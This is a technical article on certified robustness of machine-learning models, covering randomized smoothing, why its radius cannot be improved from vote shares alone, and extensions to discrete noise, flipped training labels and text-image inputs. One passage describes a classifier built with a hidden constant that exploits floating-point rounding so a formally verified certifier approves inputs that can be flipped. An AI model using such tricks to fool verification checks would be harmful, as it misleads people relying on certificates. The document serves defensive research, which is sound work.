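# Tightness of certified robustness bounds for learned policies and models

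## What does a robustness certificate promise, and when is it called tight?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack on a model's input, up to a stated size, can change the model's answer or, if the model controls something over time, push its performance below a stated level. Certified robustness is the field of machine learning that studies how to produce such proofs. Researchers often call a certificate "tight", meaning roughly that no stronger guarantee could be proved. But they use the word for at least three different claims, and a certificate can satisfy one while badly failing another.

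The demand for proofs grew out of adversarial perturbations. An image classifier, usually a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can usually find a change to the picture that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network choose a different class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how researchers proposed many defences that seemed to work, and how stronger attacks later broke most of them. A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because a different attack may still succeed.

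### Budgets and norms

A proof about "every small change" needs a definition of small. An image can be represented as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and a perturbation is a list of amounts to add to them. A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

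If an attacker brightens one pixel of a grey image by 3, darkens another by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the perturbation has size 7 in the ℓ1 norm, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. The attacker's budget is the largest size allowed, and the inputs within that budget of the original form the perturbation ball. For a two-pixel image, the ball is a diamond under ℓ1, a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

On real images, a budget in one norm is not comparable with the same number in another. Cohen and colleagues note that, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels allows the attacker to change every pixel by 8 at once. On a 224 by 224 colour image, which has about 150,000 values, that change has an ℓ2 size of about 12.

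The budget is one part of the threat model, the list of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Most work on certificates also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters.

### Certificates, radii and smoothed models

Write f(x) for the model's answer on input x. A certificate at budget ε proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and answer with the highest, so the proof reduces to minimising the lead of the class chosen at x over each rival, across all such x′. If every minimum is above zero, the answer cannot change. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes a successful attack as giving an upper bound on the model's robustness and a certificate as giving a lower bound.

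One of the simplest certificates uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the lead changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the lead is 3 and L is 10, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.3 to reduce the lead to zero. The certified radius is the largest budget at which the certificate still guarantees the same answer, here 0.3. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies this Lipschitz check, which takes milliseconds per input.

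Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and that carry a certificate at a given radius. It is a lower bound on what *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand every allowed perturbation. On ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, from a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. Their best figure was 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0.

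These figures come from randomized smoothing, which can start from any classifier, called the base model. The method makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the base model on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed model, and not to the base model. The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so a small perturbation cannot shift the vote very far. The certificate depends only on the vote shares. With two classes and a winning share p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

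### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that some allowed perturbation can flip, and complete if it certifies every input that no allowed perturbation can flip. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that certifies no inputs is sound; Murray calls such a method vacuous. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete. A "yes" from one of these methods guarantees a stable answer, but a "no" does not necessarily mean that the model is vulnerable (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*).

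The running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 neurons, for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. The scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reflect the field's view that a wrong result is much worse than no result. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for giving up, and −150 for a wrong result.

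Soundness also depends on what the proof assumes. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round their results. Murray added a huge constant inside a handwritten-digit classifier and subtracted its effect one layer later. In real arithmetic the two cancel almost perfectly, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the budget that the network classified differently when run. The same search on normally trained networks found no such failures, so the danger is mainly in models from untrusted sources.

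A smoothing certificate holds only with a chosen probability, typically 99.9%, because it relies on a sample estimate of the vote share, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Zargarbashi and colleagues go further by deliberately giving up soundness for individual inputs. Their method instead limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves an answer that an attacker has flipped. In return, the certification step needs one run of the model, compared with 1,950 for their smoothing baseline.

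### Policies, environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program acts repeatedly instead of answering once as a classifier does, and its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The environment is whatever the policy acts on, such as a video game or a physical machine. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. An observation is what the policy receives about the current state, such as one frame of the screen. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the total reward is the sum of its rewards. If an episode is one round of the video game Pong, the policy moves the paddle, each observation is a frame, and the total reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

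Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who perturbs the observations under one ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of the squared perturbation sizes over all steps may not exceed this budget. With a budget of 1 and an episode of 100 steps, the attacker can perturb every observation by 0.1, or perturb only one observation by 1, such as when the ball reaches the paddle in a game like Pong. The attacker is also adaptive, choosing each perturbation after seeing what has happened so far.

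The certificate gives a lower bound on the expected total reward under such an attack, or on the probability of reaching a given reward, though the policy may well choose different actions. Since the same policy can be fragile in one game and robust in another, the worst case here is an environment-policy pair, meaning a task together with the policy acting in it.

### Three claims that share a word

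Cohen and colleagues prove that their smoothing certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation larger than the certified radius, they construct a base model that produces the same vote shares but whose smoothed version changes its answer under that perturbation. Two earlier guarantees for the same kind of smoothing were loose by this standard, because every smoothed model was more robust than they indicated. Kumar and colleagues make the corresponding claim for policies, with an environment-policy pair in place of the base model.

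Murray uses "tight" differently, for verifiers that never underestimate robustness, so the bound equals the true robustness of the particular network being examined. Cohen and colleagues prove this too, but only when the base model is a two-class linear classifier. Smoothing then leaves the model's answers unchanged, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary between the classes. They also call this "tight", but they note in a footnote that the sense is different. Li and colleagues treat tightness as a matter of degree and rank methods by it, with complete methods at the top.

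Researchers also measure tightness experimentally, by attacking a certified model with budgets somewhat above its certified radius and counting how often the attack succeeds. Cohen and colleagues report such a test under the label "empirical tightness". If attacks succeed just beyond the radius, the certificate is close to the model's true robustness. If they fail, the certificate may understate robustness or the attack may be weak. Kumar and colleagues could not tell which was the case when their smoothed policies performed better under attack than their certificates guaranteed.

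A certificate is *tight* if at least one model consistent with the facts the certificate uses attains its bound. It is *exact* if the bound equals the true robustness of the particular model being certified. Neither term refers to agreement between the bound and the results of attacks, which is an empirical measurement.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, give definitions that make the relation precise. Let h be the actual base model and let G be the set of all base models that match the known facts about h. For any model g, let p(x + δ, g) be the share of votes for the original answer after a perturbation δ. Then:

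- the tight bound is the minimum of p(x + δ, g) over every allowed δ and every g in G;
- the exact bound is the minimum of p(x + δ, h) over every allowed δ.

Because h belongs to G, the tight bound cannot exceed the exact one. Ettedgui and colleagues call the difference between them the underestimation. They show that it approaches 1, the largest possible value, as the input dimension grows for one artificial family of models.

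### A tight bound that is far from exact

The gap appears even in one dimension, as shown by this numerical example based on a construction by Cohen and colleagues. The noise has σ = 1, and the point to certify is x = 0. The "band" model returns B for inputs between −0.613 and 0.613, and A everywhere else. Adding noise to x = 0 puts 54% of the noisy copies outside the band, so the smoothed model returns A with a vote share of 0.54. The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1.

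Now compare a "threshold" model that answers A below 0.1 and B above it. At x = 0 it also gives A 54% of the votes. An attacker who pushes the input to the right gets very different results from the two:

| Input after the attack | Votes for A, band model | Votes for A, threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.2 | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.2% |

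The threshold model loses its majority as soon as the perturbation exceeds 0.1, so the bound is tight. The band model keeps its majority under any perturbation, because the largest share of noisy copies falls inside the band when the input is at its centre, and moving the input in either direction only adds votes for A. The band model's true radius is therefore infinite, while its certified radius is 0.1. Narrowing or widening the band can make the certified radius any positive number, however small, while the true radius stays infinite.

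Both models receive the same certificate because it depends only on the vote share, which is 0.54 for both. No other derivation from the vote share alone could separate them, so a researcher who wants a larger radius for the band model has to learn more about the model or smooth it differently. A user who reads the radius of 0.1 as an estimate of how much tampering the model can withstand would be right about the threshold model and very wrong about the band model. A tight bound is the best that can be proved from the given information, but it doesn't show how robust a particular network is.

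## Why can the Gaussian smoothing bound not be improved from the vote share alone?

The certificate of Cohen and colleagues uses only the fact that the base model outputs A on noisy copies of the input x with probability at least p. When an attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies surround x + δ, where nobody has measured the vote share. The proof therefore finds the lowest vote share A could have there under any base model consistent with that fact. If that share is more than half, A also has a majority under the actual base model.

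The base model could be any function, including a huge neural network, but we only need to search over regions of inputs, because the vote for A depends only on the region where the base model answers A. That region has probability at least p under the noise around x. Among all regions that meet this condition, the worst case is the one with the smallest probability under the noise around x + δ.

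### Finding the worst region

To see how to find it, suppose a noisy copy can land in only four cells, and the attack changes their probabilities as shown below. A cell's likelihood ratio is its probability under attack divided by its probability without the attack.

| Cell | Probability without attack | Probability under attack | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
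| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

If a model with p = 0.7 answers A in cells 1, 3 and 4, its vote share for A rises to 0.8 under attack. If another model with the same p answers A in cells 1 and 2, its share falls to 0.3. The second model is the worst case because it answers A in the cells with the lowest likelihood ratios, which lose the most probability under attack.

The general rule is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. A statistician sees one observation, which comes from either a "null" or an "alternative" distribution, and wants to detect the alternative as often as possible without exceeding a fixed rate of false alarms. The best test raises the alarm wherever the likelihood ratio is above some threshold. In the smoothing problem, the null is the noise around x, the alternative is the noise around x + δ, and answering B corresponds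 to raising the alarm, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 − p. The worst-case model is therefore the best test for detecting the attack within that limit, and it answers B wherever the likelihood ratio is above the threshold.

The proof is an exchange argument. Let S be the region where the likelihood ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that S has probability exactly p without the attack. Let R be the region where some other model answers A, and suppose R has probability at least p without the attack. Then, without the attack, the part of R outside S is at least as probable as the part of S outside R. The attack multiplies the first part's probability by more than t and the second part's by at most t. So R is at least as probable as S under attack, and no model that answers A with probability at least p without the attack can do worse than the one that answers A exactly on S.

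### From the likelihood ratio to a radius

For Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the shift. The point z enters only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio rises steadily in that direction and does not change at right angles to it. The points with a low ratio therefore form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and this boundary is perpendicular to δ. The worst-case model answers A on the near side and B on the far side.

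The vote shares now follow from a calculation in one dimension, because only the noise along the direction of δ matters. That part of the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For the near side to have probability p, the boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the noise a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, and the share for A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

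This is the guaranteed vote share, since every other model with the same p keeps at least as much. It stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius for two classes.

When σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the boundary of the worst-case model lies 0.64 from the input, which is also the certified radius. After a shift of 0.3, the guaranteed share is Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75. It falls to 0.61 at a shift of 0.5 and to 0.24 at a shift of 1.

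The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, which addresses the concern that the certificate might be less impressive for them because an attacker can spread a fixed ℓ2 budget over more pixels. Given a smoothed model for small images, they build one for images with twice the width and height. The new model averages each two-by-two block of pixels before classifying, uses noise of 2σ instead of σ, and certifies twice the radius. This doubling only matches the increase in image size, because a perturbation copied into all four pixels of each block has twice the ℓ2 size of the original.

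### More than two classes

With several classes, the certificate can use two facts: the winner A has a share of at least pA, and every other class has at most pB. The worst case for the runner-up, B, follows from the same lemma in the opposite direction. The model answers B on the half-space farthest along the direction of the attack, where probability grows the most, and the share for B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares become equal at

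R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

and for any smaller shift A still wins.

If A has 90% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, the radius with σ = 0.5 is 0.73 instead of the two-class 0.64. The formula can also certify a winner without a majority, giving a radius of about 0.10 when A has 45% and the runner-up has 30%. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which gives the two-class radius. They found that the votes A did not get usually went almost entirely to one other class, so this simplification reduces the radius only slightly.

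### The converse theorem

The argument so far shows that the radius R is safe. The second theorem of Cohen and colleagues proves the tightness claim from the previous section. For any shift δ longer than R, some base model has exactly the shares pA and pB, but its smoothed version no longer predicts A after the shift. This is the model constructed in the proof of the first theorem, which predicts A on the near half-space, B on the far one, and other classes in between.

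The theorem assumes that pA + pB is at most 1, since otherwise the two half-spaces would overlap. True vote shares always satisfy this, but a certificate may use a low estimate of pA and a high estimate of pB that sum to more than 1. Replacing pB with 1 − pA is then valid and gives a larger radius, so the condition excludes no useful cases.

Together, the two theorems show that the perturbations δ that can be proved safe from the vote shares alone form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. Every shift shorter than R preserves the prediction of all models with these shares, and every longer shift changes the prediction of at least one. The region is a ball because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the guaranteed share depends only on the length of δ. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same formula for ℓ1 budgets. The bound is tight for these too, because an ℓ1 ball of radius R fits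 inside the ℓ2 ball and touches it where the attacker changes a single pixel value.

The worst-case model is different for each direction, however. A half-space model that loses votes as fast as possible when the input moves towards its boundary gains votes when the input moves away, and its votes don't change when the input moves parallel to the boundary. The converse theorem shows that, for any given direction, some model with the same vote shares loses votes as fast as the bound allows. It doesn't show that a single model does so in every direction.

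### The vote has to include every noisy copy

The argument compares the probability of one fixed region before and after the shift. It can fail if a system discards some noisy copies, such as those the base model is unsure about, and counts votes only among the rest. The share is then a ratio of two probabilities, and the shift changes both. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The system discards every copy between −1 and 1, answers "0" below −1 and answers "1" above 1. At x = −0.1, the answer "0" gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the smoothed answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away, so the certificate is false.

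Counting all the copies fixes this problem. At x = −0.1, "0" has 18.4% of them, "1" has 13.6%, and the system discards the rest. The formula for several classes then gives a radius of 0.1, exactly the distance to the point where the answer changes. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the share among the remaining copies guarantees no positive radius unless something else is known about the filter. For any such share between one half and 1, they can construct a filter that puts the change of answer as close to the input as they like. In a case study of AuditVotes, a released filter, they found changed answers inside radii calculated from the remaining votes.

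### Why the bound is exact for linear models

A two-class linear model classifies an input by the sign of w·x + b, which divides the inputs into two half-spaces. If the input lies at distance D from the boundary, a noisy copy falls on the other side with probability 1 − Φ(D/σ). The vote share is therefore Φ(D/σ), and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D, the true distance to the boundary.

When the boundary is flat, changing the noise level doesn't change the certified radius. For an input 0.64 from the boundary, noise of 0.5 gives a vote share of 0.90 and noise of 1 gives 0.74, but the certified radius is 0.64 in both cases. The true radius of a curved model, such as the band model in the previous section, can be larger than the certified one because its boundary bends away from the flat worst case.

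### A second proof, from slopes

After Cohen and colleagues released their paper, Levine and colleagues published a more general result, as did Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Both groups ask how fast the vote share can change as the input moves, instead of comparing two positions of the noise. The proof also covers base models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a definite vote.

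A simple version of the bound uses a single limit on the slope of the smoothed score that holds everywhere. Salman and colleagues prove that the score changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance, which is about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. If A has 90% of the votes and B has 10%, the gap of 0.8 can shrink by up to 3.2 per unit, so the certified radius is only 0.25. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of no more than 0.31.

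The better version uses the fact that the maximum slope depends on the current score. Among all base models with smoothed score p at a given point, the score changes fastest for a half-space, at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. For σ = 0.5, the rate is 0.80 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.35 at a score of 0.9. When a model's score is near 1, few noisy copies lie near its boundary, so a small shift moves few of them across.

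Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed score cancels this variation, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes gives 1/σ for every score. So Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the running example, it starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it cannot reach zero, which corresponds to half the votes, before a distance of 0.64.

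*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, shows that this makes smoothing a case of the ordinary Lipschitz certificate. After the Φ⁻¹ transformation, the lead of A over B can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of perturbation, and dividing the lead by that rate gives Cohen and colleagues' radius for several classes. For most networks, a Lipschitz constant that is easy to calculate is far too large to be useful, but smoothing gives one that depends only on the noise. The second proof still has the same worst case as the first, because the half-space makes the slope as steep as possible.

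### Where the earlier bounds lost ground

The two earlier, looser guarantees came from Lécuyer and colleagues, who proposed smoothing as a provable defence, and then from Bai Li and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues rederive both formulas in their own notation. Evaluating the three formulas for σ = 0.5, with all the remaining votes going to one rival, gives these certified radii:

| Share of the winner | Lécuyer and colleagues | Bai Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
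|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

Lécuyer and colleagues used an inequality from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. The inequality limits the probability of any answer without the attack to at most e^β times its probability under attack, plus a small constant γ. This limit is linear, but the true relationship is curved, so using it weakens the guarantee. Their version also requires β to be at most 1. As a result, their radius can never exceed about 0.57σ, even if the answer is A for every noisy copy, while the tight radius grows without limit as A's vote share approaches 1.

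Bai Li and colleagues used Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. Running a model on two sets of noisy copies cannot increase the divergence between them, so if the two sets are similar enough, the votes are too similar for the winner to change. This argument is sound, but each divergence reduces the relationship between the two sets to a single number. Some pairs of vote counts are consistent with that number even though no base model could produce them, and the bound has to cover those pairs as well. The Neyman-Pearson bound is tight because it covers only pairs that some base model can produce.

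### What could still improve after 2019

The theorems fix the radius for a given σ and given vote shares, but they do not limit how high the shares can be. Certified accuracy has since risen with the same formula. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with a ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time. Later that year, Salman and colleagues reached 56% with the same type of network by training it on images altered to fool the smoothed model, so that it would vote more consistently near each image. At radius 2.0, the figure rose from 19% to 28%. They note that they did not change the certification method and that the whole gain comes from a better base model.

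A method by Carlini and colleagues (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network, to remove most of the noise before passing the image to a large classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that this method certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, where the 2019 figure was 37%. The 2019 numbers therefore reflect how well base models could handle noise at that time.

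Raising the noise level σ, the other quantity in the formula, increases the radius for a given vote share but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. The best σ differs between images, and Sun and colleagues prove that a system may choose it separately for each input, as long as the choice stays constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed model chooses σ and has its own certified radius, within which the choice stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

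## How is a worst-case model built for other kinds of noise and attack?

Gaussian noise leads to a half-space because its likelihood ratio rises steadily in one direction. Noise that flips bits or replaces words gives only a few distinct ratios, and there is no direction for them to rise in. The exchange argument from the previous section still works, because it depends only on the likelihood ratios. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, turn it into a general procedure. For one particular attack and a winning class A with vote share p, the steps are:

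1. Group the possible noisy copies by likelihood ratio, and sort the groups from the smallest ratio to the largest.
2. Assign the groups to A in that order until their total probability without the attack reaches p.
3. If the last group would take the total past p, assign only the fraction of it that is needed.
4. Add up the probability under attack of everything assigned to A. This is the guaranteed vote share.

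### An example with flipped bits

Suppose the input is a list of bits, the noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.2, and the attacker changes one bit from 0 to 1. The other bits have the same distribution with and without the attack, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio and leave only two groups:

| Value of the attacked bit in the noisy copy | Probability without attack | Probability under attack | Likelihood ratio |
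|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

For p = 0.9, the worst-case model returns A on the whole first row, which has probability 0.8 without the attack but only 0.2 under it. The remaining 0.1 comes from the second row and grows to 0.4 under attack. The guaranteed share is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so A keeps its majority. For p = 0.85, the second row contributes only 0.05, which grows to 0.2, and the guaranteed share is 0.4. The break-even point is p = 0.875, where the guaranteed share is exactly one half.

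Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem. The goal is to maximize the total value of the goods in a bag of limited capacity, and any item can be divided. Here the capacity is 1 − p, the maximum probability that the model answers B without the attack. The value of an outcome is its probability under attack. By the exchange argument, the best strategy is to take the goods with the most value per unit of capacity first. This greedy rule could fail if the goods had to stay whole.

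The bound is tight because the procedure constructs a model that attains it. For p = 0.9, that model always outputs A when the noisy bit is 0 and outputs A with probability one half when it is 1. This model is valid because Lee and colleagues allow base models with random outputs. A deterministic model would have to use the other bits to determine when to output A. It cannot produce a probability of exactly one half from bits that each flip with probability 0.2, but it can get arbitrarily close if there are enough other bits.

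### From one attack to every attack within the budget

The procedure handles a single attacked input, but a certificate has to cover every attacked input, so the next step is to find the attack with the lowest guaranteed share. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with noise that adds an independent uniform amount between −γ and γ to each pixel. The noisy copies fill a cube around the input, and the attack shifts the cube. The likelihood ratio is 0 in the part of the original cube that the shifted cube leaves uncovered, 1 in the overlap, and infinite in the newly covered part. The worst-case model assigns A to the uncovered part first, so A loses all of that part's probability.

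The worst attack therefore leaves the smallest overlap. With γ = 1 and an ℓ1 budget of 0.8, changing one pixel by 0.8 leaves an overlap of 60%, while changing two pixels by 0.4 each leaves 64%. For p = 0.9, these attacks reduce the guaranteed share to 0.50 and 0.54. Concentrating the whole budget on one pixel is always worst, and the certified ℓ1 radius is γ(2p − 1), or 0.8 here. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst attack shifts every pixel by the full amount, and the overlap shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. For a 224 by 224 colour image with the same noise and vote share, the certified ℓ∞ radius is about 0.000007.

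The main result concerns ℓ0 budgets, which limit how many values the attacker changes but not by how much. The noise keeps each value with probability α and otherwise replaces it with another allowed value, chosen at random. Every attack that changes r values then produces the same groups with the same probabilities, so a single calculation gives the vote share that A needs to withstand any of them. In the bit example, A needs 87.5% for one changed bit, 96.9% for two and 99.2% for three.

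For ImageNet, this calculation took about four days for each combination of α and r. Lee and colleagues used very large integers because the probabilities were too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The result applies to every model with images of that size. Much of the work could be avoided, because the unchanged values cancel just as the other bits do in the example. With this noise, they certified 53.8% of ImageNet test images against one changed value, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. Against seven changed values, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%.

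Two tight bounds can give different certified radii for the same smoothed model, as an experiment on black-and-white handwritten digits shows. Adding Gaussian noise to a bit and rounding the result to 0 or 1 is equivalent to flipping the bit with a fixed probability, so both certificates apply. The discrete certificate gave an average radius of 3.46 changed pixels and the Gaussian one 1.80. The Gaussian radius is smaller because that bound must cover base models that read the unrounded values, while the discrete bound covers only those that read the rounded bits. In the bit example, a flip rate of 0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.59. For p = 0.9, the Gaussian formula guarantees a share of 0.34, compared with 0.6 from the discrete calculation.

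Even the discrete bound can be far from exact. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of one or two pixels on the digits. The smoothed model withstood all one-pixel attacks on 95.4% of test images, close to the certified 92.1%. It withstood all two-pixel attacks on 92.6%, but the certificate covered only 77.4%. They also calculated exact worst cases for a restricted type of decision tree that predicts a property of molecules. The general procedure underestimated the tree's vote share under attack by an average of 0.36 for one changed feature and 0.40 for two.

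### Flipped training labels

The procedure does not require the noisy object to be an image or the function being smoothed to be a trained classifier. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to a whole training process. Their attacker flips some of the training labels, for example by marking spam emails as legitimate so that a spam filter learns to let a particular email through. The function they smooth takes the training labels as input, trains a classifier on them and returns its prediction for one test example.

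With two classes, each label is a bit, so the bit example applies directly. If the noise flips 20% of the labels at random, and at least 87.5% of the classifiers trained on the noisy labels classify an email as spam, changing any single training label cannot alter the majority. Flipping 40% of the labels reduces the required share to 66.7%, but leaves the classifiers much less to learn from.

Estimating this vote share by sampling would mean training thousands of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear least-squares classifiers, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, then gives a lower limit on the vote share without sampling. The guarantee is certain, unlike that of ordinary smoothing. But the limit may be below the true vote share, which makes the certificate more conservative even when the step from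 vote share to radius is tight.

On Dogfish, a task of telling dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, the method kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the noise modestly reduced accuracy without an attack, from 99.1% for the undefended classifier to 94.5%.

### Inputs with both text and images

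Many current models take both text and images as input, and an attacker can change both. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace tokens, the word pieces that make up the text. They show that it is unsound to certify the image and text separately and then treat the model as robust to any combined attack that stays within both limits.

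To see why, suppose the bit example also includes one ordinary number, with Gaussian noise of σ = 1, and let p = 0.9. If the attacker changes only the bit, the guaranteed share for A is 0.6. If the attacker shifts only the number, the certified radius is 1.28. Now suppose the attacker does both, shifting the number by 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the product of the ratios for its two parts, and sorting by this product gives a new worst-case model. This model almost always answers A when the noisy bit is 0. When the bit is 1, it answers A only if the noisy number falls on the side of its original value opposite the shift, which happens half the time without an attack. Under attack, the share for A falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.45, so A loses its majority even though each change is well within its own certificate. With the bit changed, the largest safe shift is 0.32.

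Purely discrete noise also complicates the calculation. In the bit example, as the likelihood-ratio threshold rises, the probability of the region below it jumps from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1. No threshold gives exactly 0.9, so the procedure has to split a group. Gaussian noise spreads each group over a continuous range of ratios, so exactly one threshold t gives the required p, and the worst-case model no longer needs to answer at random.

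Delattre and colleagues use this to reduce the certificate to a search for one number. Let w(z) be the probability of a noisy text z without the attack and w′(z) its probability under attack, and let r be the size of the shift in the image. For each text, define

c(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) ln( t·w(z)/w′(z) ).

The threshold t is set so that the sum of w(z)Φ(c(z)) over all texts z equals p. The guaranteed share is then the sum of w′(z)Φ(c(z) − r/σ). This share provably never rises as r grows, so checking the full image budget is enough. For the text, the method either tries every allowed change or uses noise that treats all changes of the same size alike.

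One test of the method used a safety filter and 400 examples in which the text and the image were each harmless alone but unsafe together. On the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a nontrivial certificate, the average certified ℓ2 radius for the image was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 when the image was certified alone. These radii are not comparable with those for majority votes, because the smoothed filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies are unsafe, or about one in 22,000. Such a low threshold makes an "unsafe" answer much easier to certify, but it also makes false alarms likely if the base filter makes even rare mistakes on harmless inputs. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint method certified an average of 0.33 changes, compared with 1.02 for text alone.

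### A tight slope with a loose radius

A researcher can also derive a radius from a limit on how fast the vote share changes, as in the second proof for Gaussian noise. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, found that such a limit can be tight without making the radius tight. Their noise draws a random cut between 0 and 2λ for each pixel, whose value lies between 0 and 1. The cut divides that range into two pieces, and the noise replaces the pixel with the midpoint of the piece containing it. If the cut is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value was. (For λ below 0.5, the method makes several cuts.)

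An attack changes a noisy pixel only if the cut falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability δ/(2λ) for a change of size δ. Adding these probabilities over all pixels shows that the vote share changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance, which gives a certified radius of 2λ(p − ½). This rate cannot be lowered in general. For λ of at least 0.5, a base model that answers A when the first noisy pixel is above 0.5 reaches it, because raising the first input pixel from 0 to 1 increases A's share from 0 to 1/(2λ).

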